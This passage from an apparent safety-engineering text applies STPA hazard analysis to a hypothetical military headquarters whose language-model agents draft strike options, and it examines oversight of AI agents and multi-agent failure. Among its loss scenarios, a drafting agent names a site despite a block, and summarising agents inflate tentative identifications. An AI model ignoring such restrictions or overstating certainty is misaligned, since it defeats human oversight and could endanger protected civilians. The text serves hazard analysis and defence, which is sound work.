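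The drawing that follows uses the middle boundary. It includes the five agents, the three people, the list, and each approved order until the unit has carried it out. The model supplier and the relief organisations stay outside. The analysts write down their assumptions that the supplier gives notice before changing a model and that relief organisations report new clinics within a day. If either assumption proves false, the boundary needs to move. Other analysts might have started with a different boundary, and Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly produce different control structures from the same material, which is a good reason to put assumptions in writing.

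### Drawing the control structure

Leveson and Thomas derive the drawing from the constraints. They give each controller responsibilities and the control actions needed to meet them, then ask what the controller has to know and which feedback would supply it. On an aircraft, for example, the brake control unit must pulse the brakes during a skid, so it has to detect skids, which requires wheel speed. At the headquarters, the reviewer must not forward an old picture, so the reviewer has to know how old the picture is, which requires the time of the oldest report behind each option.

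A first drawing of the workflow, written as a table, might look like this:

| Control action | Controller | What it directs | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request options | Commander | The orchestrator | The package of options |
| Approve or reject an option | Commander | The unit that would act on it | A summary of each option |
| Forward the package | Reviewer | The package, which goes to the commander | The draft and its source reports |
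| Return the package | Reviewer | The orchestrator, which must have it reworked | The revised draft |
| Assign a task | Orchestrator | The other four agents | Each agent's result |
| Release a draft for review | Orchestrator | The draft, which goes to the reviewer | The reviewer's decision |
| Clear or block a site | Site-status agent | The drafting agent, which may use only cleared sites | None |
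| Update the list | Data steward | The protected-site list | None |

In a diagram, commands point down and feedback points up. The commander would be at the top, followed by the reviewer, the orchestrator, and then the other agents. The site-status agent would be above the drafting agent because it limits what the drafting agent may use. The data steward would be to one side, above the list.

"Forward" is hard to classify because the package travels up to the commander. Its contents are feedback, but letting it through is the reviewer's decision, so the analysts should show both. Leveson and Thomas think that confusing commands with feedback rarely matters much. Analysts who draw a command as feedback will not examine it in the third step, but if they do the fourth step thoroughly, they should find the same problem when they ask what happens if that feedback is missing or late.

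Control actions with the same label can also carry different authority. In Baumgart and Punnekkat's quarry example, an operator requests control of a vehicle, and the system that runs the fleet can grant or reject the request. The commander's request for options is an order that the orchestrator has no power to refuse. The table should include this difference, because an analyst who knows the quarry example might assume that the orchestrator checks the request first.

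An arrow also doesn't guarantee that the command is followed. A block tells the drafting agent to leave out the clinic, but the agent may still include it. Doshi and colleagues argue that something independent of an agent should enforce its rules by checking each tool call before it runs. The drawing would look the same whether the block were a sentence in the drafting agent's instructions or a separate program that removed blocked sites from the draft. A separate program would give much better assurance, but the analysts can wait to choose until they know what the block has to achieve.

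### When an agent is a controller

An article about Google's reliability engineering, also published by USENIX, lists four conditions for control that come from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. The orchestrator meets all four. Its goal is to finish a package, it affects the process by assigning tasks and releasing drafts, its model is a record of the remaining work, and it observes the state through the results it receives from the other agents.

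The site-status agent has a goal, can clear or block sites, and gets its model of the situation from the list. It is poorly equipped as a controller because it can't observe whether the drafting agent respects a block, but it still counts as one because it issues a command.

The summariser and the identification agent are sources of feedback rather than controllers, although their work can have large effects. If the identification agent labels a truck as a rocket launcher, the truck may end up as a target. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for purposeful decisions made to achieve a goal. They point out that a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond without having any authority over it. If the headquarters later gave the identification agent the job of choosing which objects go into the options, its label would become a command and the drawing would have to change.

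The drafting agent is a controlled process. It receives tasks from the orchestrator and restrictions from the site-status agent, and it issues no commands. An agent can also be both a controller and a controlled process. For example, the orchestrator controls the site-status agent, which controls what the drafting agent may use. In the drawing by Carlucci and colleagues, the software engineer and the coding agent each have both roles.

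An agent's role can also depend on which control loop the analysts are studying. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags possible bomb plots. They study how human overseers keep the agent working properly by sampling both flagged and unflagged chats. The controlled process therefore includes the agent and the intelligence officers who receive its flags. An analyst studying how those officers stop attacks would instead draw the flags as feedback. Barrett and colleagues exclude interactions among several agents, so their example offers little help with a summariser whose output feeds an identification agent.

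### What serves as an agent's process model

The Moscow aircraft's software had a process model with one value, airborne or landed. A language-model agent's process model is more complicated. It draws on at least four sources, and different people can change each one.

Several parties influence how the site-status agent checks the warehouse. The headquarters' developers wrote its instructions, which might tell it to treat a site as clear if nothing on the list lies within 200 metres. Its context, the text it has to work with during the task, includes the summariser's description of the place as "a storage building". The agent also retrieves data from the list, and what the list returns depends on the steward. The supplier provides the agent's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to text. These may lead it to treat a warehouse as an unlikely place for patients.

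Barrett and colleagues describe an AI controller's process model as the understanding it gained from training and fine-tuning. That covers the weights, but the clinic opened yesterday, so training could not have included it. In this workflow, the most important facts reach the agent through its context and its lookups. Doshi and colleagues note that agents often add tool output to their context, where it can affect all their later reasoning. In the same way, one misleading phrase from the summariser can become part of the process model of every agent that reads it.

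Another problem is that STPA separates a controller's process model from its control algorithm, the procedure by which it chooses a command, while in a language model the same weights contribute to both. *RL-STPA* (2026) makes a related point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy through trial and reward. STPA's steps map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller's policy comes from training.

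After a bad clearance, analysts at the headquarters can read the instructions, the context and the retrieved data, but they can learn about the weights mainly by testing. They should therefore record which of these four sources is supposed to supply each important fact. Information about the clinic, for example, should come from the list. If it came only from a report that the summariser happened to mention, the agent might block the site one day and clear it the next.

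Even an accurate drawing does not show whether everyone has the same information. Baumgart and Punnekkat criticise STPA's control structure for leaving out the states of the systems in it. Suppose the site-status agent clears the warehouse at 8:00, the steward adds the clinic to the list at 8:10, and the drafting agent uses the clearance at 8:20. Every arrow is correct, but the steward and the drafting agent now have contradictory information. They suggest adding formal models to check for such conflicts. A small headquarters could at least keep a second table showing which version of the list each agent used, and when.

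### Why a data-flow diagram is not enough

The developers probably already have a diagram of how data moves through the workflow. Reports go to the summariser, summaries to the identification agent, locations to the site-status agent, and everything to the drafting agent. The developers may well ask why the analysts want another diagram.

According to the USENIX article on Google's reliability engineering, such diagrams do not show the system's goal, what each part is responsible for, or whether an interaction that is safe in one context is dangerous in another. They also become hard to read as they grow, and a diagram with more than 100 nodes gives an analyst no obvious place to start looking for flaws.

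On the headquarters' diagram, the summariser and the site-status agent would each have an identical arrow to the drafting agent, even though one carries information the drafting agent may use as it sees fit and the other carries a limit it must keep to. The steward's update would be an arrow into a database, with no sign that a return arrow is missing. A data-flow diagram is complete when it shows all the data that moves, so it can't show that someone needs information they never get.

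It is still useful for checking the control structure, since feedback in the drawing that has no matching data flow probably does not exist. The control structure can be worth drawing even if the analysis goes no further, which is why Google began its STPA training with this part alone.

### Signs of a poor drawing

Analysts can find several faults in the table of control actions before starting the third step. Some are mistakes in the drawing and others are faults in the workflow that the drawing reveals, and analysts can tell which only by asking the people who do the work.

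**A command with no feedback.** The steward updates the list but receives no feedback on whether the site-status agent is using the new version. The USENIX article describes a failure caused partly by missing feedback. In 2021, a Google program that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use received figures that were too low for an important service, and calculated a reduced allowance for it. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that the change was pending. The reduction went ahead and caused a significant outage.

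The old-picture constraint needs a time limit for each kind of target, but nobody in the table is responsible for setting one. The reviewer may have a personal rule of thumb, and the orchestrator may have a default from its developers. Carlucci and colleagues found similar gaps in AI companies' published safety frameworks.

The orchestrator and the reviewer both decide whether a draft is ready, the orchestrator before releasing it and the reviewer before forwarding it. Each could leave it to the other to check how old the reports are. Leveson and Thomas warn that overlapping control can spread responsibility too thinly, but they also give a good reason for it: any of several operators can abort a dangerous operation. So the analysts should write down what each check covers rather than automatically remove one.

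The reviewer gets the source reports, while the commander, who cannot read them all, gets a summary of each option. The problem is that the agents write these summaries, so the commander approves the agents' work based on their own account of it. The analysts can go back to the commander's responsibilities to work out what each summary must contain. It would need at least the time of the oldest report, the version of the list, and any disagreement between agents about what a site is.

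The no-halt constraint requires that someone be able to stop an approved action, but none of the eight control actions does this. The commander can reject an option only before approving it. The site-status agent can block the warehouse at any time, but its block goes to the drafting agent, which has already finished. In practice, an officer would probably radio the unit. That may work, but the drawing does not show who would make the call or how that person would learn that the warehouse had become a clinic. Leveson and Thomas allow analysts to continue with an incomplete drawing, so the team can record the missing halt command and examine the eight control actions that exist.

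## Finding commands that are unsafe in context or in combination

In the third step of STPA, the analysts ask when each of the eight control actions would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and under the worst outside conditions. The definition includes context because engineers would leave out a command that was always dangerous. Releasing a draft for review is a normal part of the orchestrator's job, but it becomes dangerous when, for example, the draft names a site that nobody has checked.

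### Four ways a command can be unsafe

A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways:

- The controller does not give it.
- The controller gives it.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Only commands that have a duration can be unsafe in the fourth way. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. If the brakes work only while the software sends the command, the software can start on time but stop before the aircraft has slowed enough. If the designers use separate "start" and "stop" commands instead, neither has a duration, and the same danger comes from sending "stop" too early. The analysts will find the problem either way, provided that both commands are in their drawing.

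Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete. That is plausible for a single command, because a controller either gives it or doesn't, and a command has a start and sometimes an end. They put commands of the wrong size or in the wrong direction under the second type. For instance, the orchestrator might set the search radius for a site check to 50 metres when the check needs 200. Analysts still have to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, which is most of the work, and the four types don't ensure that they will find them all.

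*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) recommends building a separate context table for each control action. For the release command, the analysts might start with three yes-or-no facts: whether every clearance matches the location in the draft, whether the oldest report is within its age limit, and whether the reviewer already has an earlier draft. These give eight contexts, and for each one the analysts ask whether releasing the draft, or not releasing it, would lead to a hazard. The table makes it hard to skip a combination of these facts, but it doesn't reveal relevant facts that the analysts left out.

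### Writing the entries

Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. In "The orchestrator releases a draft when the site-status agent has not cleared every site in it (wrong site)", the controller is the orchestrator, the type is "given", and the control action is the release. The context begins at "when", and the hazard's short name is in brackets.

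Leveson and Thomas warn against two mistakes. The first is to write the result in place of the context, as in "The orchestrator releases a draft, which leads to an attack on a clinic". Analysts can't write a useful requirement from that entry because it doesn't show when the orchestrator should have held the draft back. The second is to write what the controller believed, as in "The orchestrator releases a draft when it wrongly believes that the sites are clear". The context should give the true state of the world, and analysts can use the fourth step to look for the reasons behind a false belief. The second mistake is tempting with language-model agents because they often write out their reasoning, which an analyst can copy into the entry.

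The entries for the release and forward commands might look like this:

| Type | Orchestrator: release a draft for review | Reviewer: forward the package to the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The orchestrator does not release a corrected draft when the reviewer still has one that presents the clinic as open to attack (wrong site). | The reviewer does not forward a newer package when the commander is about to decide from one that is past its age limit (old picture). |
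| Given | The orchestrator releases a draft when a clearance in it covers a different location from the one in the draft (wrong site). | The reviewer forwards a package when the data steward has added one of its sites to the protected-site list since the site check (wrong site). |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The orchestrator releases a draft before the site-status agent has answered for every site in it (wrong site). | The reviewer forwards a package after its oldest report has passed the age limit, still to be set, for that kind of target (old picture). |
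| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Not applicable, because a release is a single event. | Not applicable, because forwarding is a single event. |

Holding a document back is cautious only if nobody is using an earlier version. It feels cautious either way, so the "not given" row is easy to neglect.

Leveson and Thomas would keep the orchestrator's entry even if the reviewer would catch a draft with the wrong clearance. An aircraft may have a second braking system, but its designers still don't want the first one to fail to brake on landing. The reviewer may also miss the error because they are tired or assume that the orchestrator has already compared the locations.

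They also advise analysts to check every "not applicable" entry in the table. In one of their examples, an aircraft's crew can switch off the brake controller. This command has no duration, so "too long" does not apply to it, but the analysts will still consider a controller that stays off too long when they examine the command to switch it on again. That reasoning requires an opposite command. The reviewer can return a draft that the orchestrator has released, but nobody can recall a package that the reviewer has forwarded, so the table has no place for a package that stays in front of the commander for too long. The analysts should add the missing recall command to their drawing, beside the missing halt command.

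Leveson and Thomas treat an entry that fits none of the hazards as a sign that a hazard may be missing. For example, "The reviewer does not forward any package when the commander needs options" seems serious but leads to none of the three hazards on the list. It fits none of them because the analysts earlier decided not to count failure of the operation as a loss, and the entry gives them a concrete reason to reconsider that decision.

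### A clearance for the wrong place

The listed case of a clearance that covers a different location can occur even when every agent does its job. Suppose the data steward has already added the clinic to the protected-site list. The identification agent has used the reports to locate a rocket launcher in an empty yard, 600 metres from the warehouse that now houses the clinic.

| Second | Event | Location in the draft | Location the clearance covers |
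|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | The site-status agent finds nothing on the list near the yard and clears the site. | Yard | Yard |
| 55 | The identification agent reads a better report and corrects the coordinates. | Warehouse | Yard |
| 70 | The orchestrator sees that every task is complete and releases the package. | Warehouse | Yard |

The reviewer now has a package that presents the clinic as open to attack, with a clearance attached. The clearance was correct for the yard, and the new coordinates may well be correct for the launcher. The orchestrator has a result for every task it assigned.

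The danger comes from the order of events. If the correction had arrived at second 35, the site-status agent would have looked up the warehouse and blocked it. If it had arrived at second 80, the package would have shown the launcher in the yard, with a valid clearance for the yard, and the hazard would have been outdated information about the launcher's location. Only a correction in the 30 seconds between the clearance and the release produces this error. Changing the speed of the release would not help, since the orchestrator would attach the same clearance at second 56 or second 700. A rule that clearances must be less than a minute old would not help either, because this one was 30 seconds old.

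Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. A developer testing the site-status agent gives it a location and compares its answer with the list. The agent passes because it cleared the yard and the yard was not on the list. A developer testing the identification agent compares its coordinates with the object's true position, so the correction improves its score. For the orchestrator, a developer might check that it releases the draft when it has every result and waits when one is missing, and it passes too. All three agents could pass thousands of such tests without an error, because none of the tests includes a location that changes after it is cleared.

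The agents behave in the workflow exactly as they did in their separate tests, but those tests don't show how one agent's work can change the meaning of another's. A test of the whole workflow could catch this, but only if a correction happened to come between the clearance and the release. Testers who use a fixed set of clear reports may never see the identification agent correct itself.

Analysts can describe the case in standard STPA, where it matches the orchestrator's "given" entry in the table. If a clearance stays in force until the site-status agent withdraws it, the case also matches an entry of the fourth type, in which the site-status agent continues a clearance for too long after the coordinates have changed. The correction has no entry because the identification agent provides feedback, not commands. The analysts would therefore have to come up with the context "the coordinates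 have changed since the clearance" without a prompt from the drawing.

They would also have a separate entry for each of the two controllers. The orchestrator could compare the locations before releasing the draft, or the site-status agent could withdraw its clearance. The format doesn't prompt an analyst to check whether each is relying on the other to act. Two MIT doctoral theses, both supervised by Leveson, are attempts to fill this gap.

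### Johnson's analysis of coordination

*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) argues that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on controllers whose decisions depend on one another. The thesis adds steps to STPA in which analysts examine how coordination could lead to an unsafe command. They work from four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs. Johnson calls the result STPA-Coordination and makes the same additions to CAST, the procedure for analyzing past accidents.

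The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Applied to the timed release, each of these four raises a different question:

- **Authority:** Who can cancel a clearance? The site-status agent can, but it has no reason to do so unless it learns of the correction.
- **Communication:** Does the correction reach the site-status agent, or only the drafting agent?
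- **Predictability:** Does the orchestrator expect a location to stay fixed once the identification agent has reported it?
- **Common understanding:** What does "clear" refer to? The site-status agent cleared a set of coordinates, while the drafting agent may take the word to mean that the launcher is a permissible target wherever it is.

In *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress that coordination is not the same as communication. The headquarters could send every correction to all five agents and still release the wrong clearance, unless the site-status agent is also told to search again and the orchestrator is told to wait.

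Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to plans to bring unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with an official hazard analysis and its requirements. According to the thesis, the method gave additional insight into hazardous scenarios and led to further recommendations. Johnson also used the extended form of CAST to analyze a friendly-fire accident involving a Patriot missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reported advantages over the government's accident reports in finding influences on the accident and recommending changes. However, Johnson both developed the method and made the comparisons, and already knew what had gone wrong in the Patriot case.

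A Norwegian team has since used the method on a course for people who operate several drones at once. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) observed operators who managed up to three drones and switched between two roles, directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. During these switches, operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague. Alerts about new detections sometimes overwhelmed them. They were also unsure which sensor the drones would favour and whether a drone would carry on with a task.

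The headquarters could easily have the first of these problems. A reviewer's comment such as "check the warehouse again" might be an order to the orchestrator or a note for the drafting agent, and an agent that reads it in its context has to guess. The study is limited as evidence for the method, though. The observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course, and those observations prompted the analysis. Stensrud and colleagues say that the method gave a completeness that ad hoc methods could not, but they did not run another method for comparison. Their study is better evidence that the nine elements help people sort out coordination problems than that they help people find new ones.

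The work also takes time. Pennington and colleagues recorded 54 hours of modelling for a "loyal wingman", a drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter. They linked the time spent on the later steps to a growing need for creativity and knowledge of the system.

### Kopeikin's analysis of teams

Johnson's elements help analysts ask about the relationship between controllers. An entry in standard STPA has one controller and one command. In STPA-Teaming, the method in Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), an entry can combine the commands of several controllers so that analysts can find gaps in authority, overlaps, faulty transfers and mismatches. Faulty transfers include those that never happen, as when the AWACS crew left the helicopters with the en-route controller.

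*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) sets out the procedure for two controllers that can each give the same two commands. Each controller may or may not give each command, which makes 16 combinations. Analysts then ask in which contexts each combination would lead to a hazard.

Suppose the headquarters changed its workflow so that both the orchestrator and the reviewer could hold a draft and order a new site check. Here are four of the 16 combinations, for a draft whose clearance covers the wrong location:

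| Orchestrator | Reviewer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does neither | Does neither | The package reaches the commander with the wrong clearance. |
| Only orders a check | Only orders a check | The package reaches the commander while two checks are still running. |
| Only holds the draft | Only holds the draft | Each waits for the other to order a check, and the commander is left with an older package. |
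| Only holds the draft | Only orders a check | The check can correct the error, if the hold lasts long enough. |

Holding the draft is safe or unsafe depending on what the reviewer does, as the last two rows show. Someone looking at the orchestrator alone might miss this and conclude that holding the draft is safe.

The last row also depends on timing, so in the second part of the procedure the analysts compare when one controller's command starts or ends with when the other's does. For two controllers with two commands, this gives eight orderings to examine. In one, the orchestrator ends its hold before the reviewer's check ends, so the draft still leaves with the old clearance.

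Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. The method identified causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Using the same system makes the comparison useful, but a second analysis would probably find something new with any method. A stronger test would give two teams the same design and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA-Teaming.

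Kopeikin and colleagues also examined 101 interactions between controllers described in the aerospace literature for nine patterns, such as shared authority, transfers of authority, and changes in team membership. Systems still being designed had more complex interactions than systems already in use, though they caution that the sample does not represent all systems. Agent workflows can easily have several of these patterns. For example, an orchestrator that starts extra agents during a busy hour changes the team's membership, so a diagram drawn in the morning may omit controllers that are running by noon.

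One of their examples resembles the headquarters' arrangement. Software proposes a plan for a group of drones, and a human operator approves it. Because the software keeps updating the plan, the operator has to keep restarting the review and approves the plan too late, when it no longer meets the aims of the mission. A reviewer at the headquarters could get stuck in the same way if the orchestrator released a new draft after every incoming report. The commander would then receive nothing, even though each draft improved on the last.

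### How the number of cases grows

Eight control actions that can each be unsafe in four ways give 32 entries to consider, which a small team could cover in a few meetings. Combinations take much longer. The eight actions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 (4 × 4) cases, for a total of 448. At ten minutes a case, that is about 75 hours. Groups of three would add another 3,584 cases. Each case is only a prompt, and may yield no unsafe combination or several in different contexts.

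The total depends on how the analysts label the commands. The drawing treats "clear or block a site" as one control action and "approve or reject an option" as another. Splitting both would give ten actions and 720 cases for pairs. The first is worth splitting because a missing clearance keeps a site out of the draft, while a missing block can leave an earlier clearance in force.

Some cases can be ruled out without further analysis. If a clearance were the only one of the original eight actions that lasted over time, the other seven could not stop too soon or continue too long, and the 448 cases would fall to 273. Software may take over some of the remaining work. *FASR* starts from the premise that analysts still do most of STPA by hand, which is slow and prone to error, and presents a tool that uses an engineering model of the system to search for unsafe control actions automatically.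 Developers could probably build such a model for an orchestrator with fixed rules, but it would be much harder to build one for an agent whose next step depends on how it interprets text.

Kopeikin addresses this with an algorithm that automates part of the search and keeps the number of combinations manageable through abstraction, which means treating several cases as one until there is a reason to separate them. A simple version for the headquarters would treat the orchestrator and the reviewer as a single team. The analysts would ask whether either of them held the draft and whether either ordered a check, without asking which one. That reduces the 16 combinations to four. The analysts would then examine the individual controllers only for the team-level combinations that looked dangerous.

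A team-level answer can look safe even when some of the cases it covers are unsafe. For example, "Someone held the draft and someone ordered a check" covers nine of the 16 combinations, including some in which both controllers order a check. If the steward updates the list between the two checks, one may clear the warehouse and the other may block it, and the drafting agent may use whichever result arrives last. Analysts who accepted the team-level answer would not examine that case.

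Grouping commands can hide problems too. If the analysts merged "release" and "forward" into "pass the package on", they would lose the pair in which the orchestrator and the reviewer each rely on the other to check the age of the reports. Reducing the four types to "given" and "not given" would cut the 448 cases to 112, but it would make the timed release look the same as a normal run, in which the site-status agent gives a clearance and the orchestrator gives a release.

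Before relying on a grouping, the analysts can check where it puts cases they already know to be dangerous, such as the timed release and the two conflicting site checks. If any of these cases falls into a group they were about to set aside as safe, they need to split that group again.

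## Explaining how an unsafe command arises and writing requirements against it

The entries from STPA's third step describe when a command is dangerous. In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain why anyone would give such a command, then turn each scenario into a requirement that a tester can check. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes, such as "summariser error". A scenario has to run from the cause to the hazard, because a cause alone doesn't show which command it affects or what else has to happen before someone gets hurt.

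### Five places to look

Suppose a draft presents the warehouse near the crossing as open to attack, although it is now a clinic. The analysts go round the control loop of the site-status agent and ask what could have gone wrong in each of five places:

- **The controller's reasoning.** The agent finds the clinic on the protected-site list but concludes that the entry refers to the building next door.
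- **Its process model.** The agent relies on a clearance it gave yesterday, before the clinic opened.
- **Its feedback.** The search returns only the 20 nearest sites, and the clinic is the 21st.
- **The path of the command.** The agent blocks the warehouse, but the network drops the message.
- **The controlled process.** The drafting agent receives the block and names the warehouse anyway.

Faulty reasoning, a wrong process model or poor feedback can lead the site-status agent to clear the clinic. The same draft appears if that agent gives the right command but the network drops it or the drafting agent ignores it. Analysts who looked only for bad commands would miss those cases.

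The places overlap, especially in a language model, but it matters little which heading a scenario goes under as long as someone writes it down.

Feedback deserves particular attention because the software around an agent discards a lot of it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes several points where this happens to a diagnostic agent. The software trims a tool's output to fit a size limit before the model reads it, and later drops old parts of the conversation. A finding is also lost if a worker agent doesn't pass it to the agent that writes the verdict. These losses are systematic because they depend on how the trimming rule fits the structure of the data. If patrols always report the location first and any civilians last, a rule that trims the end of long reports will remove any mention of civilians every time.

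### How multi-agent systems fail

Analysts can also look for scenarios in records of past failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. Flaws in system design, such as poor task or role instructions, accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and inadequate checking of results for 23.5%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links these categories to three places where people can put checks: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the joint result.

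The percentages are a weak guide to which scenarios matter most at the headquarters. The models are now old, a language model did most of the labelling, and an agent that never finishes a task counts as a failure even if it endangers nobody. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that different language models disagree about why a run failed, which casts further doubt on the labelling. It also found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so analysts can't rely on error logs to find these failures.

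Individual cases can be more useful than the totals. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The headquarters passes work along in much the same way.

### A "possible" launcher becomes a launcher

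A patrol reports a "possible rocket launcher under netting" on the east bank. The object is a bridging truck that belongs to friendly engineers. The summariser condenses 40 reports and writes "rocket launcher under netting, east bank". The identification agent reads the summary and records a hostile launcher. The site-status agent correctly finds no protected site nearby, and the drafting agent writes an option to attack. The reviewer sees that the draft matches the identification record and forwards the package.

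The unsafe control action is "The reviewer forwards a package when one of its targets is a friendly vehicle (wrong site)". The reviewer's decision made sense given the reviewer's process model, but that model came from feedback that was missing one word. The patrol's report is in the package, but the reviewer has no particular reason to open it. The draft matches the record, but this shows only that both came from the same summary, just as "tally two" confirmed only the number of helicopters.

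Language models make this kind of change fairly often. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and to rewrite the scientific sentences as news and the radiology sentences in plain language. On average across these tasks, the models changed how certain the text sounded in 30% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had offered a lung disease as one possible explanation for an abnormality, and the paraphrase attributed the abnormality to the disease.

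A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty in 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. At the headquarters, the patrol's words go through four rewrites, by the summariser, the identification agent and the drafting agent, and then in the commander's summary. With the scientific sentences, though, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so removing a later stage might not help much.

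Belem and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Making a model always choose its most probable next word increased the distortion, which is a problem because developers often use that setting to make output repeatable.

The study's measurements have limits. Another language model judged which text sounded more certain. It agreed with the average human view better than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly with one another. The study also used single sentences. Fitting 40 reports on a page leaves a summariser less room for hedges, so the problem could be worse at the headquarters than in the study.

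A summary can also lose something that no single report contains. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. It compared a single agent that played a game eight times and kept its whole history with eight agents that played once each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. The designers had written out the rules within the same limit, so the notes had enough room for them. Even so, between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost when agents relied on notes instead.

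Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Changing the agent caused no loss if the new agent received the full record. When the writer of each note could read the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, at least for the stronger models. Telling writers to record their evidence made little difference.

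At the headquarters, one report might mention planks, another a pontoon, and a third some engineers asking for fuel. None of them identifies the truck. A running summary could drop each detail before the next arrived, while a new summary written from all three reports could connect them. Liu's percentages come from puzzle games, so they won't carry over to intelligence reports, but the headquarters can easily require the summariser to work from the original reports each time.

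The main requirement from this scenario concerns the uncertainty itself:

*Every identification must carry the reporter's original wording, a confidence level, and any alternatives that nobody has ruled out. Only a new report or a named person may raise the level.*

The alternatives are included because a later step would need them to revise a judgement. *LProp* (2026), which proposes a way to pass uncertainty between an agent's steps, points out that a score alone does not convey them. For example, "launcher or bridging truck" gives the reviewer a reason to call the engineers, which "70% launcher" does not.

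A tester can send 300 reports with tentative identifications through the whole workflow and check whether the packages still mark them as tentative. If all 300 do, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because the 95% upper limit after zero failures in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. Having ordinary software copy the confidence field would be safer, because no agent could then reword it. The summariser could still drop "possible" when it first fills in the field from free text, so the patrol should choose the confidence level on a form.

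### Two agents miss the same clinic

Suppose the headquarters adds a second site-status agent to check the first one's clearances. The data steward has listed the clinic under the relief organisation's name, with the address of a gate on the next street. The first agent reads the entry, concludes that it refers to another building, and clears the warehouse. The second agent, which runs on the same model, reads the same entry and draws the same conclusion. The orchestrator then releases the draft with two clearances.

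The unsafe control action is "The site-status agent clears a site when the site is a clinic (wrong site)". In one scenario, the fault is in the reasoning. In another, both agents reason soundly, but their feedback is out of date because they search a day-old copy of the list. The analysts need both scenarios because they lead to different requirements.

The second agent helps much less if it tends to miss the same protected sites as the first. Suppose each agent misses 5% of protected sites. Out of 10,000 sites, the first agent misses 500. If the second agent's errors are independent, it misses 5% of those 500, so 25 sites (0.25%) get past both checks. If it instead misses 60% of the sites the first agent missed, 300 sites (3%) get past both, which is twelve times as many.

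Testing each agent separately would not reveal the difference. The second agent still misses 500 sites, 300 that the first agent also missed and 200 that the first agent caught, so it scores 95% in either case.

The assumed 60% is not extreme. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better in 400 cases with known preferences. The models were right about 92% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. If two judges each err at rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err on the same item is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, both err on 4.8% of items, which is about 60% of the items that the first judge gets wrong. Given the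 uncertainty in the measured correlation, this share could be roughly 47% to 71%.

This figure has two limitations. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding a building on a list. The reference answers could also contain mistakes, and accurate judges would all appear to err together on those items. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but a few bad labels would matter more for models that are wrong only 8% of the time.

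Buying the second agent from another company may not help much. In the same study, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's models (0.40). Errors were much less correlated between leading models and small open-weight models (0.07), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. By the same arithmetic, a small model would still repeat a little under half of a leading model's errors.

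Other results show that the correlation between models' errors depends heavily on the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors on a set of 62 tasks (0.12), but a correlation of 0.90 among a group of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This figure covers only cases in which both models err, whereas the assumed 60% is how often the second model errs at all.

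Adding agents also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard calculation from the correlation between pairs of models predicted only 0.11%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if they share a blind spot. Under majority voting, for example, the judges that share it can outvote the one that doesn't. A block from any one agent should therefore keep a site out of the draft, however many others clear it.

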